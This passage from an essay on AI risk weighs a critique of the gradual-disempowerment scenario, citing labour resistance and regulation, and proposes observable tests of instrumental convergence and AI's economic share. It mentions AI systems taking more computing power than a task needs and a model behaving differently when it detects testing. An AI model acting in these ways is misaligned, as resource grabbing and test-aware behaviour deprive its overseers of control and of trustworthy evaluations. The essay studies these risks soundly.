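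In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and his co-authors' scenario for treating people as onlookers and for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People who lose their jobs or independence may organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

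Political resistance has already slowed AI's access to energy in some places, as the pauses on data centres in New York and Texas show. But Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose this kind of power. The criticism is therefore most convincing for the years before AI can replace most workers and soldiers. Laws that people win in those years might outlast their bargaining power, but only if people can still enforce those laws.

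### Premises that observation could test

Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind these arguments on existing AI systems, although no present experiment can show what a superintelligence would do with the Sun. They could give an AI a small task and access to far more computing power than it needs, then measure how much it takes. If more capable models consistently took more than their tasks required, that would support instrumental convergence. It would be evidence against the claim that ambition automatically grows with ability if they stopped when the work was done, even when free to take more.

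Similar tests could measure whether an AI, without being told to, gives up a little of what it wants in order to avoid harming someone weaker. Christiano's argument needs only a very small sacrifice. The results would still be hard to apply to a superintelligence, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it's being tested, and its values could change as it becomes more capable. One well-behaved AI wouldn't settle Yudkowsky's point about competition either, since another company could build a more ambitious one.

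Gradual disempowerment is easier to track. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from that of labour and ordinary capital, along with how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. For energy, the most useful signs would be the share of income that poorer households spend on food and power, and whose supply governments cut first in a shortage. If AI's share of the economy rose sharply and governments still protected households, then governments' care for people would depend less on needing their work than Kulveit and colleagues think.
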